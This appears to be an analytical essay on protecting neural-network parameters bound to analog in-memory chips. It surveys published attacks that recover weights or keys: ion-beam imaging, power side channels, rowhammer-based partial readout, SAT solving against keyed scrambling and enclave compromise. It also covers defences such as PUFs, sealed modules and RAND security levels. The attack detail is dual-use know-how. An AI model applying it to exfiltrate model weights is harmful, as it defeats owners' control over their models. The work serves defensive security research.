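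The researchers instead used an ion beam, which deposits positive charge on the cells' metal contacts. The charge drains away through a conducting antifuse, so the contact looks bright, but builds up at an intact one, so the contact looks dark. After a day of preparation, they extracted 2,048 bits in about an hour, using a type of machine that universities rent out for around $200 an hour. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) estimates that an attacker with such equipment could extract the contents "in a matter of days".

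The image can in effect separate only two levels of current, not three, and this limitation matters for analog memory. Each contact serves two cells, and a bright contact means that at least one of them conducts. Two conducting cells should leak more current than one, but the researchers have not yet managed to distinguish one from two by adjusting the beam and the detector.

### Telling many levels apart

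If a cell's signal ranges from 0 to R and the cell can take one of L evenly spaced levels, neighbouring levels are R/(L − 1) apart. A reading is wrong if noise moves it by more than half that distance. This margin is R/2 with two levels and R/30 with 16, so the noise has to be 15 times smaller for the same reliability. Averaging N readings reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so the thief needs 15², or 225, times as many readings.

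The microscope's beam may erase the stored data before that many scans are complete. Courbon and colleagues averaged 50 scans for their clearest image, and after several such images the beam had erased the difference between the cells. Multiplying 50 scans by 225 gives more than 11,000. The real requirement might be lower because they had some margin with two levels, but smaller cells make the task harder. A modern flash cell stores a bit with fewer than 1,000 electrons. If 1,000 electrons separate empty from full, 16 levels are about 67 electrons apart and 256 levels are only about 4 apart.

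Averaging also can't remove fixed differences between cells. For example, a cell might look brighter in every scan because the insulator over it is thinner. Preparing the chip may also change the stored values. When Zonenberg and colleagues polished one sample with a beam of argon ions, the surface was excellent but every antifuse had switched to 1. They noticed because the result was so extreme, but a thief might not notice if preparation shifted an analog chip's conductances by 5 percent.

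But a thief doesn't necessarily need to identify every level. Suppose the parameters are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, and the thief can only sort them into L equal bins and use the middle of each bin as the value. The parameters have a typical size of R/√12, where R is now the width of that range, and the errors have a typical size of R/(L√12). The relative error is therefore

$$\frac{R/(L\sqrt{12})}{R/\sqrt{12}} = \frac{1}{L}$$

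or about 6 percent with 16 bins, 25 percent with four and 50 percent with two. Sixteen bins correspond to 4 bits per parameter, and the retrained model of Büchel and colleagues still worked well when they rounded its parameters to 4 bits. A thief who could read 16 levels might therefore be able to use some models almost immediately.

Designers often keep the number of levels per cell low because many levels are hard to program and read. In the chip that Wang and colleagues simulated, each cell has 16 levels, and two cells store the magnitude of an 8-bit parameter. The thief could read just the cells that hold the more significant half and still sort the parameters into 16 bins by magnitude.

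Imaging takes time, which protects large models better than small ones. The flash experiments read about 67 bytes, or 540 cells, per second. At that speed, reading a chip with 100 million cells would take a little over two days. Reading a model with a trillion parameters and two cells per parameter would take one microscope more than a century, even if one reading per cell were enough.

### Can dense or stacked memristors be probed?

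Yang and colleagues go further. They designed a defence against people who copy a memristor system by querying it, and in their threat model they dismiss probing the cells directly as "not possible". They argue that memristors are packed densely and can be stacked in three dimensions, which makes them difficult to probe without damaging their neighbours, and they mention that countermeasures against probing exist. These reasons support calling probing difficult, but not impossible, and the paper reports no attempt to probe a device.

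Density is a weaker obstacle to electrical probing than it seems, because a thief doesn't have to touch each cell. A crossbar of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million cells but only 2,000 wires, and the chip's own circuits reach every cell through those wires. A thief who could connect to them at the edge of the grid could do the same. A stack of several grids has more wires, but the chip still needs a path to every cell.

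Zonenberg and colleagues argue more generally that measuring each antifuse cell with microscopic needles will always work if the needles are precise enough, because a memory can't function unless its states differ electrically. This applies equally to analog cells. The researchers add that the method is very slow because it reads one bit at a time. If each measurement took a minute, reading a million cells would take almost two years.

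Stacking probably protects better against imaging. The upper layers hide the lower ones, so a thief would have to read and remove each layer without disturbing the next. No published experiment appears to have done this with memristors that hold many analog levels.

The thief also has only one chip to read, because no other chip holds the same device-bound parameters. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading a whole antifuse memory by cutting through the cells would destroy a few dozen chips at most, which is feasible only if many chips hold the same secret. The thief could still practise on other chips of the same type. Using two test chips, Zonenberg and colleagues took about three days to work out how the RP2350 arranges its antifuses, and they then needed only one target chip.

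Destroying the specimen also prevents the thief from measuring how it responds to inputs. Images of the cells don't show the amplifier and converter errors that the parameters compensate for, so a thief who hadn't recorded those responses before opening the chip would have no reference for correcting the transfer loss on a second device.

The claim by Yang and colleagues is therefore plausible if it means that reading out the parameters is expensive, especially from stacked memory, but not if it means that doing so is impossible. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend against assuming that any semiconductor memory is safe from readout.

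### Power and electromagnetic leaks

Side channels leave the chip intact and working. Power use can reveal parameters because a cell with conductance G under a voltage V consumes a power of G times V². If only row i is active, the crossbar consumes

$$P_i = V^2 \sum_j G_{ij}$$

so a thief who measures the power learns the sum of the conductances in the row. For example, cells of 40 and 10 microsiemens at 0.1 volts together consume 0.5 microwatts, and so do two cells of 25. To separate them, the thief needs a signal that differs from column to column, such as the power used by each column's converter. An electromagnetic probe held close to one part of the chip might also help, but most of the published work on in-memory chips concerns power.

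Architecture is easier to recover than parameters. Wang and colleagues simulated a chip that spreads its network over 23 tiles, each with its own crossbar and converters. They assumed that the attacker knows the tile design, controls the inputs and can measure each tile's power separately, but cannot access individual cells. Tiles that start at the same time probably belong to the same layer, and those that run for a long time probably belong to convolutional layers, which apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. The time the converters take indicates how many outputs a layer has. The researchers used clues like these to recover the full architecture of LeNet, a small image classifier, but recovered none of its parameters.

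Other attacks recover the inputs. *PowerGAN*, a later study led by Wang and Wei Lu, reconstructs users' private data from simulated power use. *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reports the first power measurements on a fabricated analog in-memory circuit. The 28-nanometre circuit has 256 rows and 32 columns of parameters. It computes sums with analog voltages but stores the parameters as 6-bit digital numbers in SRAM. This type of memory loses its contents when the power is off, so someone who captured the circuit switched off would find no parameters in it.

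The team ran an image network on the circuit, gave it brain scans and measured the current on two supply lines during the first layer. The pixels enter one bit at a time, and the current rises with the number of nonzero bits, so the team could estimate the brightness at each position. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the better of the two reconstructions scored 0.71. With the true share of nonzero bits, it would have scored 0.92. This is a serious problem for the patient, but the attack recovers the inputs rather than the model, and a captor who chooses the inputs already knows them.

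The current in this circuit also depends on the parameters, since a product is nonzero only if both the input bit and the parameter bit are. Counting the nonzero products would not be enough for a captor who knows the inputs to work out the parameters. One row holds 32 parameters of 6 bits each, or 192 bits, but the number of nonzero products in that row can only range from 0 to 160, so the count conveys fewer than 8 bits. The full shape of the current over time may contain more information, but Wilhelmstätter and colleagues did not try to recover parameters from it.

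Researchers have recovered complete parameters from in-memory designs, but mostly in simulation. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, attacked a digital design that stores 4-bit parameters and adds up the products with logic circuits. By choosing the inputs, they made the power use depend on a single parameter, which revealed how many of its four bits were 1. Some values have the same count, such as 7, 11, 13 and 14, which all have three. A second measurement can tell these apart by adding a known parameter of 1, which turns them into 8, 12, 14 and 15, with one, two, three and four bits set. The attack recovered every parameter, but in a noise-free simulation of a small unit. The full design contains 64 such units, whose power use would presumably overlap.

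*Analog CiM Security Analysis* (Goudzwaard, 2025) reports an attack that recovered all the parameters of an analog crossbar with 32 rows and 4 columns from the power use of its converters. Each parameter could only be −1, 0 or 1. The attack first estimated which values occurred in each row, then varied the inputs to find their positions. The crossbar was presumably simulated, since Wilhelmstätter and colleagues describe their later measurements as the first on a fabricated analog chip. Goudzwaard also tested a circuit that keeps the converters' current constant. It blocked the leak but used considerably more energy, which is a serious drawback because these chips are designed to save energy.

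In *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) also recovered fixed parameters from simulated analog circuits, this time with two types of non-volatile memory, ReRAM and MRAM. Variation between cells and random jumps in their current did not hide the parameters, and in the simulations these irregularities themselves left data-dependent traces in the power use.

Noise in general is a poor defence. Roy's dissertation, *Energy-efficient Resistive In-memory Computing Architectures* (2024), concluded that the analog noise in such chips doesn't make models harder to extract. This is to be expected, because an attacker can repeat a measurement, and averaging 100 repetitions makes random noise ten times smaller. The dissertation included work on a 22-nanometre MRAM chip, and the attacks it considers go beyond theft by using a trained model's parameters to reconstruct private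 training data.

Evidence from fabricated hardware is stronger for digital systems than for analog ones. In *SCA Strikes Back*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues fed known random inputs to a neural network on an edge device (one that runs outside a data centre) and recovered information about its layers, activation functions and parameters from a physical side channel. Sorrentino and colleagues also cite MERCURY, an attack that used measured voltage fluctuations from a digital NVIDIA accelerator design to recover a network's layout with an error rate below 1 percent. They note that nobody has validated the attack by Wang and colleagues on fabricated memristor hardware, and that measurements on in-memory chips under realistic conditions remain limited.

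Physical chips could leak less than simulated ones, since other circuits add interference and a thief may not be able to measure each tile separately. They could also leak in ways that the simulations leave out. So far, measurements on analog in-memory chips have shown leakage of inputs but not of parameters.

### What a rough copy is worth

A thief who gets only part of each parameter can use it to start training a substitute model. The main demonstration is *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), which attacked image classifiers with 8-bit parameters held in the digital memory of an ordinary computer. The attacker needed only to run a program on the machine, without special privileges or physical access.

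The attack used rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly accessing one row of a computer's main memory flips bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. The attacking program arranged for the victim's parameters to sit next to its own data, then inferred the victim's bits from which of its own bits flipped. Against ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters, about 4,000 rounds recovered around 90 percent of the top bits, which show whether each parameter is positive or negative.

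Rakin and colleagues then trained a substitute with the same architecture. They assumed that the thief had 4,096 labelled training images, about 8 percent of the original set, and could not see the victim's outputs. The leaked bits of a parameter restrict it to a certain range, and training kept it inside that range. It also minimised

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_l \lVert W^l - W^l_{\text{mean}} \rVert$$

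where 𝓛 measures the substitute's errors on the images, W^l is the set of parameters in layer l, and W^l_mean contains the midpoints of their ranges. The number λ sets how strongly training pulls the parameters towards those midpoints. A final stage of training dropped both restrictions.

| Information used | Attack time (days) | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | VGG-11 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | – | 72.7 | 70.9 |
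| Top bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| Top bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.4 | 77.2 |
| Top bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| All leaked bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 | 89.2 | 84.7 |
| Victim model | – | 93.2 | 90.0 |

For ResNet-18, the top bits closed 78 percent of the gap between the victim and a substitute that used only the victim's architecture. The less significant bits added almost nothing for ResNet-18 but helped more with VGG-11, which has 132 million parameters.

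The value of the leak also depends on how much the thief can achieve without it. On a set of traffic signs, a substitute trained with no leaked bits reached 98.7 percent accuracy, which left little to gain. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, the leak raised accuracy from 32.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with 69.7 for the victim. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge that MixMatch, a method for training with few labelled examples that needs no stolen parameters, did about 2 percentage points better than their attack. They suggest combining the two, which seems sensible, but their comparison makes the benefit of the stolen bits over the best ordinary training less clear than the table implies.

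Nobody appears to have demonstrated the same attack, a partial readout followed by retraining, on analog parameters. Rowhammer wouldn't carry over directly, because a crossbar's parameters don't sit in main memory, where another program can place data beside them. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a related attack, NeuroHammer, in which heat from heavily used memristors flips the state of neighbouring ones. It has only been simulated, and it corrupts stored values rather than reading them.

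A thief might get something like the top bits of an analog chip's parameters in another way. If the chip stores each parameter in a pair of cells, the thief can learn the parameter's sign by finding which cell conducts better. This comparison should be easier than measuring either cell accurately, because an error that affects both cells equally cancels out. It would be least reliable for parameters close to zero, where a wrong sign also does the least damage.

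Device binding would do little to degrade a rough copy made from the parameters' signs alone. Such a copy already has a relative error of about 50 percent. Adding an independent error of 9 percent, the size of the change in the two-by-two example, raises the total only to √(50² + 9²), or about 51 percent, and retraining would have to correct the much larger error anyway. The 9 percent change does matter to a thief who wants to load exact values into a second chip. This reasoning holds only if adapting to the device changes the parameters slightly. If a network relied on its hardware as heavily as Thompson's circuit did, even the signs might be a poor guide to values that would work elsewhere.

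## Tying a model to a chip with a key

An owner can bind a model to a chip with a key by scrambling the parameters before storing them, so that only that chip can unscramble them. A thief who reads every cell correctly still doesn't get a working model. The previous sections dealt with binding by physics, in which the parameters are tuned to one device's quirks. Binding by key works even if all chips behave identically, so it works for digital models too. Analog binding should therefore be compared with locked digital hardware, not with an unprotected file on a laptop.

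### What a key changes

In the two-by-two crossbar from the first section, the first column should hold conductances of 40 and 20 µS. Learning on device A changed these to 36.4 and 18.2, which are still close to the portable values. A key might instead make the chip swap the two rows, so that the column holds 20 and 40. With inputs of 0.10 and 0.05 volts, the column then passes 20 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05 = 4.0 µA instead of 5.0. The authorised chip also swaps the inputs, which restores the correct 5.0 µA.

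Both stored values are correct but in the wrong place. The designer can choose how badly a copy works without the key, whereas with binding by physics this depends on how much chips differ. A thief who has the key can recover the exact portable parameters with almost no effort. Binding by physics has no single secret to steal, so the thief has to correct many small errors, and each correction improves the copy a little.

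Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, erased cells of commercial flash memory so weakly that each cell ended up with a random conductance. They used these cells as one layer of a network and trained the network around it. They call the conductances unreproducible, and repeating the weak erase on another chip would give different ones. But a thief who measured the original chip's conductances could presumably enter them into a software model, so the protection depends on keeping them secret, as with a key.

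Ordinary encryption scrambles data much more thoroughly than simpler changes such as reordering parameters or flipping their signs, but a crossbar would have to decrypt the parameters into its cells before it could compute. Sorrentino and colleagues add that repeated encryption and decryption can shorten the life of the cells. Designers therefore prefer the simpler changes, which the chip can undo while it computes.

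### Keys from manufacturing differences

A thief could try to read a key stored in a chip's ordinary memory, as Zonenberg and colleagues read the antifuses of the RP2350. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. It is a circuit that turns random manufacturing differences into a response or key unique to one chip.

A common type of PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell has two halves, one pushing it toward 0 and the other toward 1. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger half sets the cell's starting value. The pattern of starting values is nearly the same each time a chip powers on but differs between chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the memory of some NVIDIA graphics processors behaves this way, although NVIDIA doesn't advertise it. Other PUFs take an input, called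 a challenge, and return a response that depends on the chip.

The response has to be stable, because one wrong bit usually spoils a key. If each bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a key of n bits comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each bit has a 1 percent chance of error, a 128-bit key will be entirely correct only 28 percent of the time. Most PUFs therefore need error correction and stored "helper data". According to *Deep PUF*, these add circuitry, computation and non-volatile memory, and have their own security defects.

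An attacker can still reach a key protected by a PUF, because the chip has to produce the key to use it. *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* notes that keeping a key on the chip doesn't by itself protect it against side-channel attacks. An attacker who can collect many challenges and responses may also be able to train a model to predict the PUF's other responses. Sorrentino and colleagues describe memristor PUFs as promising but unevenly tested. Many studies rely on simulations or single devices, and few measure fabricated chips through temperature changes, ageing and repeated use.

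### How RePACK reorders a model

RePACK is one of the better-tested keyed designs for analog chips. Yue, Wu and colleagues built it to hide a network's inputs, parameters and structure, and ran it on a 40-nanometre chip with resistive memory (*Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning*, 2025).

The key comes from the PUF, a separate array of resistive cells on the same chip. The team programs these cells in two steps, and random differences between them determine the bits of the PUF's response. RePACK uses this response to rearrange the network's data with a method called bipartite-sort coding. When the chip runs the network, the PUF array acts directly on the computing array, so the key never has to leave the chip. Peking University, where much of the team works, reports that this takes no extra clock cycles.

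An example simpler than RePACK's circuit shows how bits can determine an order. Suppose a chip has four values, a, b, c and d, and its PUF produces the bits 0, 1, 1 and 0. The chip puts the values marked 0 before those marked 1 and stores them as a, d, b, c. Someone who knows only that two of the four bits are 1 has six bit patterns to try.

The PUF appears stable. The team found no errors in 144K bits after 100 million reads, and also tested it at different supply voltages and temperatures and after long baking. They report an error rate below 6.78 × 10⁻⁶, which is one divided by the number of bits (147,456). At that rate, a 128-bit response would contain an error about once in 1,150 uses. But finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the rate is that low. A rate three times as high would still produce an error-free sample about 5 percent of the time, and would cause an error in about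 one response in 380.

### What 5.77 × 10⁷⁵ measures

Yue and colleagues report that RePACK raises the "enumeration complexity" of a core with 128 columns to 5.77 × 10⁷⁵. This number equals the number of ways to choose 128 items from 256:

$$\binom{256}{128} \approx 5.77 \times 10^{75} \approx 2^{252}$$

It therefore seems to count the ways of dividing 256 positions into two equal groups, just as the toy version divides four. *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival design, gives a much lower figure for RePACK of 2.4 × 10³⁷ possibilities, the number of ways to choose 64 items from 128.

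Either number is too large for a thief to find the arrangement by trying every possibility. At a trillion guesses per second, trying even the lower number of arrangements would take more than 10¹⁷ years.

A large number of possible arrangements doesn't mean that a thief has to try them all. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper because they can work out the letters one at a time. Similarly, if a thief can test part of an arrangement separately from the rest, the total number of arrangements is a poor measure of the work involved.

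The number also doesn't measure how hard it is to read the PUF. RePACK derives its key from resistive cells and stores the parameters it protects in resistive cells too. A bit that stays the same through 100 million reads may even be easier to measure from outside than a finely graded parameter, because it probably has only two well-separated states. The number also doesn't measure the chip's side-channel leakage or how well a thief could do by retraining the scrambled network.

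### Other keyed chips

Rahman and Burleson's keyed permutor sits between the inputs and the rows of a crossbar, and a secret key determines which input reaches which row. For an array of 128 rows, it adds 2.34 percent more transistors and allows about 2¹⁰⁹ keys (6.5 × 10³²). The number of possible keys can differ from the work needed to find the right one.

The design swaps rows in groups of three. An array of 128 rows has 42 such groups, with two rows left over. Each group can be ordered in six ways, which gives 6⁴², or about 2¹⁰⁹, possible keys. If the 2¹⁰⁹ figure was calculated this way, and if a thief can test each group separately, finding the whole key takes at most 42 × 6 = 252 trials.

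Rahman and Burleson tested the permutor only in circuit simulations, with made-up parameters instead of trained ones, so they measured its overhead but not how badly a network performs without the key. On a larger array, their two security mechanisms together increased power use by about 10 percent. The permutor also needs secure storage for its key, and they recommend changing the key periodically.

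*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) takes the key from a PUF instead. In a binarized network, every parameter and every signal between layers is +1 or −1. Each column adds up the products of its parameters and inputs to get y, then outputs +1 if y is at least as large as a threshold B and −1 otherwise. If the key bit for a column is 1, the owner replaces B with 2 − B and flips the signs of all the column's parameters, which turns y into −y. The chip then flips the column's output back.

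The extra 2 is needed when the sum exactly equals the threshold. Suppose both are 2, so the original column outputs +1. The flipped column's sum is −2 and its threshold is 0, so it outputs −1, which the chip flips to +1. If the threshold were −2, the flipped column would output +1 and the chip would wrongly flip it to −1. Adding 2 works because sums and thresholds in this scheme are always even, so they can't differ by 1.

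The researchers combined such flips with swaps of rows or columns. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96.7 percent with the key to less than 15 percent without it, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The added logic increased power use by less than 1 percent. But they assume the attacker can never see the PUF or its responses.

They also measured the scrambled network's accuracy without letting the thief retrain it. The network's first layer has 784 × 512 = 401,408 parameters, while the longest key for it has 1,176 bits. A thief who has the scrambled layer and some labelled images therefore has to find far fewer unknown values than someone training the layer from scratch. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would help the thief.

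An earlier scheme from the same group, which swapped columns according to the bits of a PUF key, has already failed. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) recovered the key and, with it, the secret parameters and thresholds. The newer scheme adds flips and row changes, which may or may not stop a similar attack.

Chen and colleagues come closest to combining a key with physically binding the model to one chip. Their 28-nanometre chip uses two digital keys, one that flips signs and one that changes how large each parameter appears. A third, analog key comes from the transistors in series with the memristors. These transistors switch on at slightly different voltages, so the same memristor setting gives a different current on another chip. A computer sends the digital keys to the chip, but the analog key never leaves it.

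The chip sorted heart signals into five categories. When an attacker loads both digital keys and the encrypted parameters into another chip, accuracy stays below 40 percent. This is a large drop, but it doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need to restore the accuracy. It might not take much, because the network has only about 23,000 parameters.

During programming, the chip applies the keys while it measures each cell, and adjusts the cell until the measurement matches the original parameter. An attacker who has the digital keys and controls the same measuring circuit should therefore be able to read the original parameters directly, because the measurement already accounts for the analog key. The cloning test doesn't cover this attack, because it moves the encrypted values to another chip.

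| Scheme | What the key changes | Claimed number of keys | Accuracy without the full key | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues (RePACK) | Order of the data | 5.8 × 10⁷⁵ | – | Fabricated chip |
| Rahman and Burleson | Which input reaches which row | 6.5 × 10³² | – | Simulated circuit |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Order and signs of rows or columns | 2¹¹⁷⁶ for the first layer | Under 15% | Small digit network |
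| Chen and colleagues | Sign and size of each parameter | 3.3 × 10³²⁷, plus the analog key | Under 40% on another chip | Fabricated chip |

### Solving for the key

*CiMSAT* (2024) tested whether keyed defences for in-memory chips resist an attacker who doesn't guess blindly. It covered 176 configurations of 14 scrambling techniques. The attack broke 90 percent of them within 1,000 seconds and 98 percent in about a day, leaving only three or four unbroken.

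Its method comes from attacks on logic locking, in which a chip's designer adds circuitry so that the chip works properly only with a secret key. *A TRAP for SAT* states that such attacks have "largely defeated" logic locking for chips made in untrusted factories, and *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) reaches the same judgement about most schemes.

A SAT (satisfiability) solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical conditions all true. The attacker uses it to find an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs, then feeds that input to a working chip. The chip's output rules out every key that would have given a different output. The attacker repeats this until all the remaining keys produce the same behaviour.

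One well-chosen input can rule out many keys. Suppose a thief knows that three rows hold conductances of 10, 20 and 40 but not which input reaches which row. If the thief applies inputs of 1, 2 and 3, each of the six possible orders gives a different output (110, 120, 130, 150, 160 or 170), so one measurement reveals the key for these rows.

An attack of this kind needs the scrambled parameters, a description of how the scheme works and a working chip that answers chosen inputs. The captor from the first section, who can both read the cells and run the device, has the necessary access. A spy who has only a copy of the cell values does not, nor does a user who sees only the final answers of a large network. The conditions are also much harder for the user to solve because many layers lie between each array and the output.

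RePACK and the schemes of Rajendran, Chen and their colleagues appeared after *CiMSAT*, so its success rates don't apply to them directly. But reordering and sign flips are easy to write as logical conditions, which suggests that the *CiMSAT* attack could also work on RePACK and the binarized networks if the thief can observe single arrays. Noise makes the attack harder, because one slightly wrong output can eliminate the right key, but the thief could repeat measurements or look for the key that fits best. An analog key is harder to write as yes-or-no conditions. *A TRAP for SAT* uses a similar difficulty to keep SAT attacks from working on chips, but this doesn't block other types of attack.

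A thief who can send inputs to a single array may not need the key. If the chip undoes the scrambling while it computes, the array's outputs reflect the original parameters, and the fitting method from the previous section recovers them. A thief who also knows the scrambled values could need far fewer inputs, since only the key remains unknown.

Keyed scrambling therefore protects best against someone who can read the cells but can't run the chip, such as a thief who destroys the chip by examining it under a microscope. It protects much less against someone who has a working chip and access to its internal signals. *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (2025) reports a scheme that adds less than 3 percent to a chip's area and withstood every attack its designers tried. That is encouraging, but given the record of logic locking, it seems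 better to wait until other people have attacked the scheme before relying on it.

### Locking ordinary digital models

Clifford and colleagues show that digital models can be bound by key without analog hardware. Their "soft locks" make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. One of them uses the fact that some processors run faster when many parameters are zero, so people often delete the smallest parameters, which is called pruning. The owner trains the model to minimise

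$$\mathcal{L}(p_1) + \lambda\,(\epsilon - \mathcal{L}(p_2))^2$$

where 𝓛(p) is the model's error after someone deletes a share p of its parameters, p₁ is the permitted share and p₂ a forbidden one. The first term keeps the error low at p₁. The second pushes the error at p₂ towards a high target ε, with a strength set by λ.

An image classifier locked in this way recognised 76 percent of images from 100 categories at the permitted setting and about 1 percent at the forbidden one. When the forbidden share was one half, about five passes through the training data restored the lost accuracy. When it was 5 or 25 percent, retraining did not fully restore it. In some cases, merely adding random noise to the parameters recovered much of the performance. A thief could also imitate the authorised hardware in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which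 would hardly deter someone who had stolen a model worth millions.

Their "hard locks" encrypt the parameters with a key derived from a fingerprint of the hardware. Decrypting an image classifier with the wrong fingerprint reduced its accuracy from 95.4 percent to 10 percent, the level of guessing. The security of a lock depends on the fingerprint. One version counts how many clock cycles a graphics processor needs for a series of additions, which gives at most 20 bits. Testing one key took about 1.3 seconds, so testing all 2²⁰ would take one processor about 16 days. A thief could finish sooner by using many processors, or by buying the right model of graphics card, since cards of the same model can share a fingerprint. Even two different NVIDIA models, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, had the same fingerprint.

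An SRAM PUF can supply a key of more than 256 bits, which is too long to guess, and can tie the model to a single processor. Unlike the scrambled analog parameters, the encrypted ones reveal almost nothing about the originals, so a thief can't use them as a starting point for retraining.

But the processor must decrypt the parameters to load the model, which leaves them in its memory in portable form. Clifford and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access to the authorised hardware, and say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own. They recommend combining the locks with stronger measures such as trusted enclaves.

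### Enclaves and sealed modules

A trusted enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that decrypts and uses encrypted data. The model's owner stores the parameters as an encrypted file and keeps the key elsewhere. When the enclave starts, it produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The owner's key server checks the attestation and releases the key only to an approved program. The enclave then decrypts the parameters, runs the model and sends out the answers.

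This arrangement is meant to protect the model even from the people who run the server. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in a paper on confidential inference that an enclave also disables debugging features so that operators can't watch or alter the computation. The paper covers only risks that arise while the model is running, not others such as insecure backups of the parameters.

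Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have shown that enclaves are weaker against someone who can open the server. Processors encrypt the data an enclave keeps in memory chips, but some always encrypt the same data at the same address identically. An attacker can connect a device between the processor and its memory, record the encrypted data and infer secrets from repeated patterns, which can include the key that signs attestations. With that key, the attacker could make an unprotected program look like a genuine enclave, and the owner's server might then send it the key to the model.

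Sealed modules address this problem by enclosing the processor and memory in a case with sensors that erase the keys if someone tries to open it. The module may have a flaw, but if the erasure works and the memory loses its contents without power, a thief gets only an encrypted file. An analog chip with non-volatile cells, however, keeps its parameters even when it is off and opened.

### RAND's security levels

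Digital models also have a common scale for discussing protection, which analog binding lacks. In its 2024 report, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers a developer can probably stop. *Security*, the talk hosted by FAR.AI, summarises SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against cybercrime groups or insiders, and SL5 as protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker estimated that most leading developers had reached SL2 and were moving towards SL3.

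The levels require a combination of measures because attackers can steal a model in many ways. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 types of attack. At SL3, RAND's requirements include interfaces that let people use the parameters without copying them freely. RAND argues that this is practical because most uses of a model don't need unrestricted access to all its parameters. An analog chip has such an interface by design, provided its owner disables or guards the circuits that read individual cells.

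Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, needs hardware that doesn't fully exist yet. SecurityWeek reports that RAND calls for completely isolated networks and for processors that decrypt parameters for use but never let the decrypted values leave. Developing such measures could take five years, and RAND considered it infeasible at the time to protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026.

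Limits on outgoing data offer a simpler protection for large models. RAND notes that the parameters of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. If a data centre let out at most 10 gigabytes a day, a model could still write a billion tokens a day, which would take up about 4 gigabytes at roughly four bytes each. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to send out one terabyte, or almost three years if they used only a tenth of it to hide the theft. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits would shorten these times, and carrying a drive out of the building would avoid the limit.

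The same limit would barely slow the theft of a model small enough for today's analog chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters takes up 100 megabytes, which a thief could copy out in less than 15 minutes. For such small models, making the parameters useless elsewhere matters more than limiting how fast a thief can copy them.

### Analog binding compared with sealed digital hardware

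Analog binding can remove two targets that digital protection leaves in place, the decrypted model and the key. An enclave has to hold exact, portable parameters while it runs, so a single flaw can expose all of them. A model that learned entirely on an analog device never exists in that form. If binding comes from physics alone, there is also no key for an insider to leak or for an attacker to obtain with a fake attestation.

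Analog designs can easily lose these advantages. A master copy makes the model portable again, and all of the keyed chips above reintroduce a secret that unlocks it. Their designers accept this because chips that differ only slightly give weak protection on their own. A key makes the copied parameters much less useful at first, but it gives attackers something else to steal.

When the device is off, a well-designed digital module is safer than an analog chip. Its stored parameters are encrypted with a method that cryptographers have publicly tried to break for decades, and nobody can guess a 256-bit key. An analog chip relies on its parameters being difficult to read and correct, and this can get easier as laboratory equipment improves. An owner could put an analog chip in a sealed module, but the module would then provide much of the protection.

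Nobody has assigned analog binding a security level or developed a standard test for it. The studies above assume different attackers and report different measures, such as the number of keys or the accuracy of an unadjusted clone. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that device researchers often report variability or noise without stating what an attacker knows, can access or wants.

A useful test would give independent attackers a working device, a second device of the same type and a fixed budget, then measure how much of the original performance they could recover. The attackers should be allowed to use the chip's own measuring circuits, solve for its key or retrain the copied parameters. An owner could then compare the cost of recovering the model, for the kind of attacker tested, with the cost of breaking an enclave.

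## Copying behaviour by querying

Premise (2), that a thief without usable parameters cannot get the capability, can be false even if nothing read from the device works elsewhere. A thief who can query the device can record its answers and use them to build a substitute model on ordinary hardware. Huang and colleagues recognised that device binding doesn't prevent this and added a separate defence.

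### Three goals

How hard it is to copy a model by querying it depends on how closely the copy has to match the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. The first is an exact copy, which gives the same output as the original for every possible input. The second is agreement, which means giving the same answer on most inputs of a certain kind, such as ordinary photographs. The third is equal accuracy, which means being right as often as the original, whether or not the copy makes the same mistakes.

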